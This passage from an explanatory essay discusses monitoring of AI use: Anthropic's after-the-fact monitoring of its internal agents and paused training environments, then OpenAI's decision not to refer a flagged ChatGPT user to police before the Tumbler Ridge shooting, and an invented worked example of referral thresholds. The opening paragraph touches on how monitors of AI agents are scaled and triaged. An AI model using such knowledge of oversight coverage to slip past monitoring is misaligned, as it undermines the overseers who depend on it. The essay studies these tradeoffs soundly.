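Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. The company also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, and a few were to stay paused until people could review them. Wider coverage should reduce misses, but it will also produce more alerts, so reviewers will need either more time or better ways to sort them.

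### When to tell the police

Even when a detector flags a possible hazard, the people who review the alert may decide not to report it. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for human review. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated calling the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police.

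On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

The cry-wolf effect does not seem to explain the decision, because nobody ignored the alert and some employees reportedly took it very seriously. The threshold for a referral was high. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required.

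OpenAI has since lowered that threshold. Its criteria now allow that someone may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account if the company discovered it under the new rules. OpenAI also promised to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

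In her letter of 26 February, she dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" earlier, which suggests that it began before the shooting. But OpenAI did not contact the police about the account until after the shooting. A company that lowers its threshold can also apply the new rule to closed cases, starting with those that fell just short of the old threshold. Otherwise the change protects people only from users the system flags in future.

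A lower threshold also sends the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, quotes OpenAI's concern that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers arrived unannounced. Users in crisis might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought doing so could lead to a police visit.

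The numbers depend on how many violent conversations are fantasy, fiction or anger. In an invented example, reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for possible violence, and five of the users go on to attack someone.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to police | 100 | 2,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 2 | 4 |
| PPV | 2% | 0.2% |

The lower threshold identifies two more attackers and adds 1,898 referrals of harmless people, or 949 for each extra attacker. Referring an attacker to the police doesn't always prevent the attack. Many people would accept 949 mistaken referrals to prevent a mass shooting, but if police stopped only one in ten of the attackers referred to them, the lower threshold would add about 9,500 mistaken referrals for each extra attack prevented, and the choice would be much harder.

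Police officers would then face the cry-wolf problem too. If only one referral in 500 concerned a real attacker, a busy force might start treating referrals from AI companies as routine. Officers can partly avoid this by checking information the company cannot see, such as earlier complaints or access to guns, before deciding whether to visit. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend if each referral contains enough detail for a quick check and the force has someone to do it.
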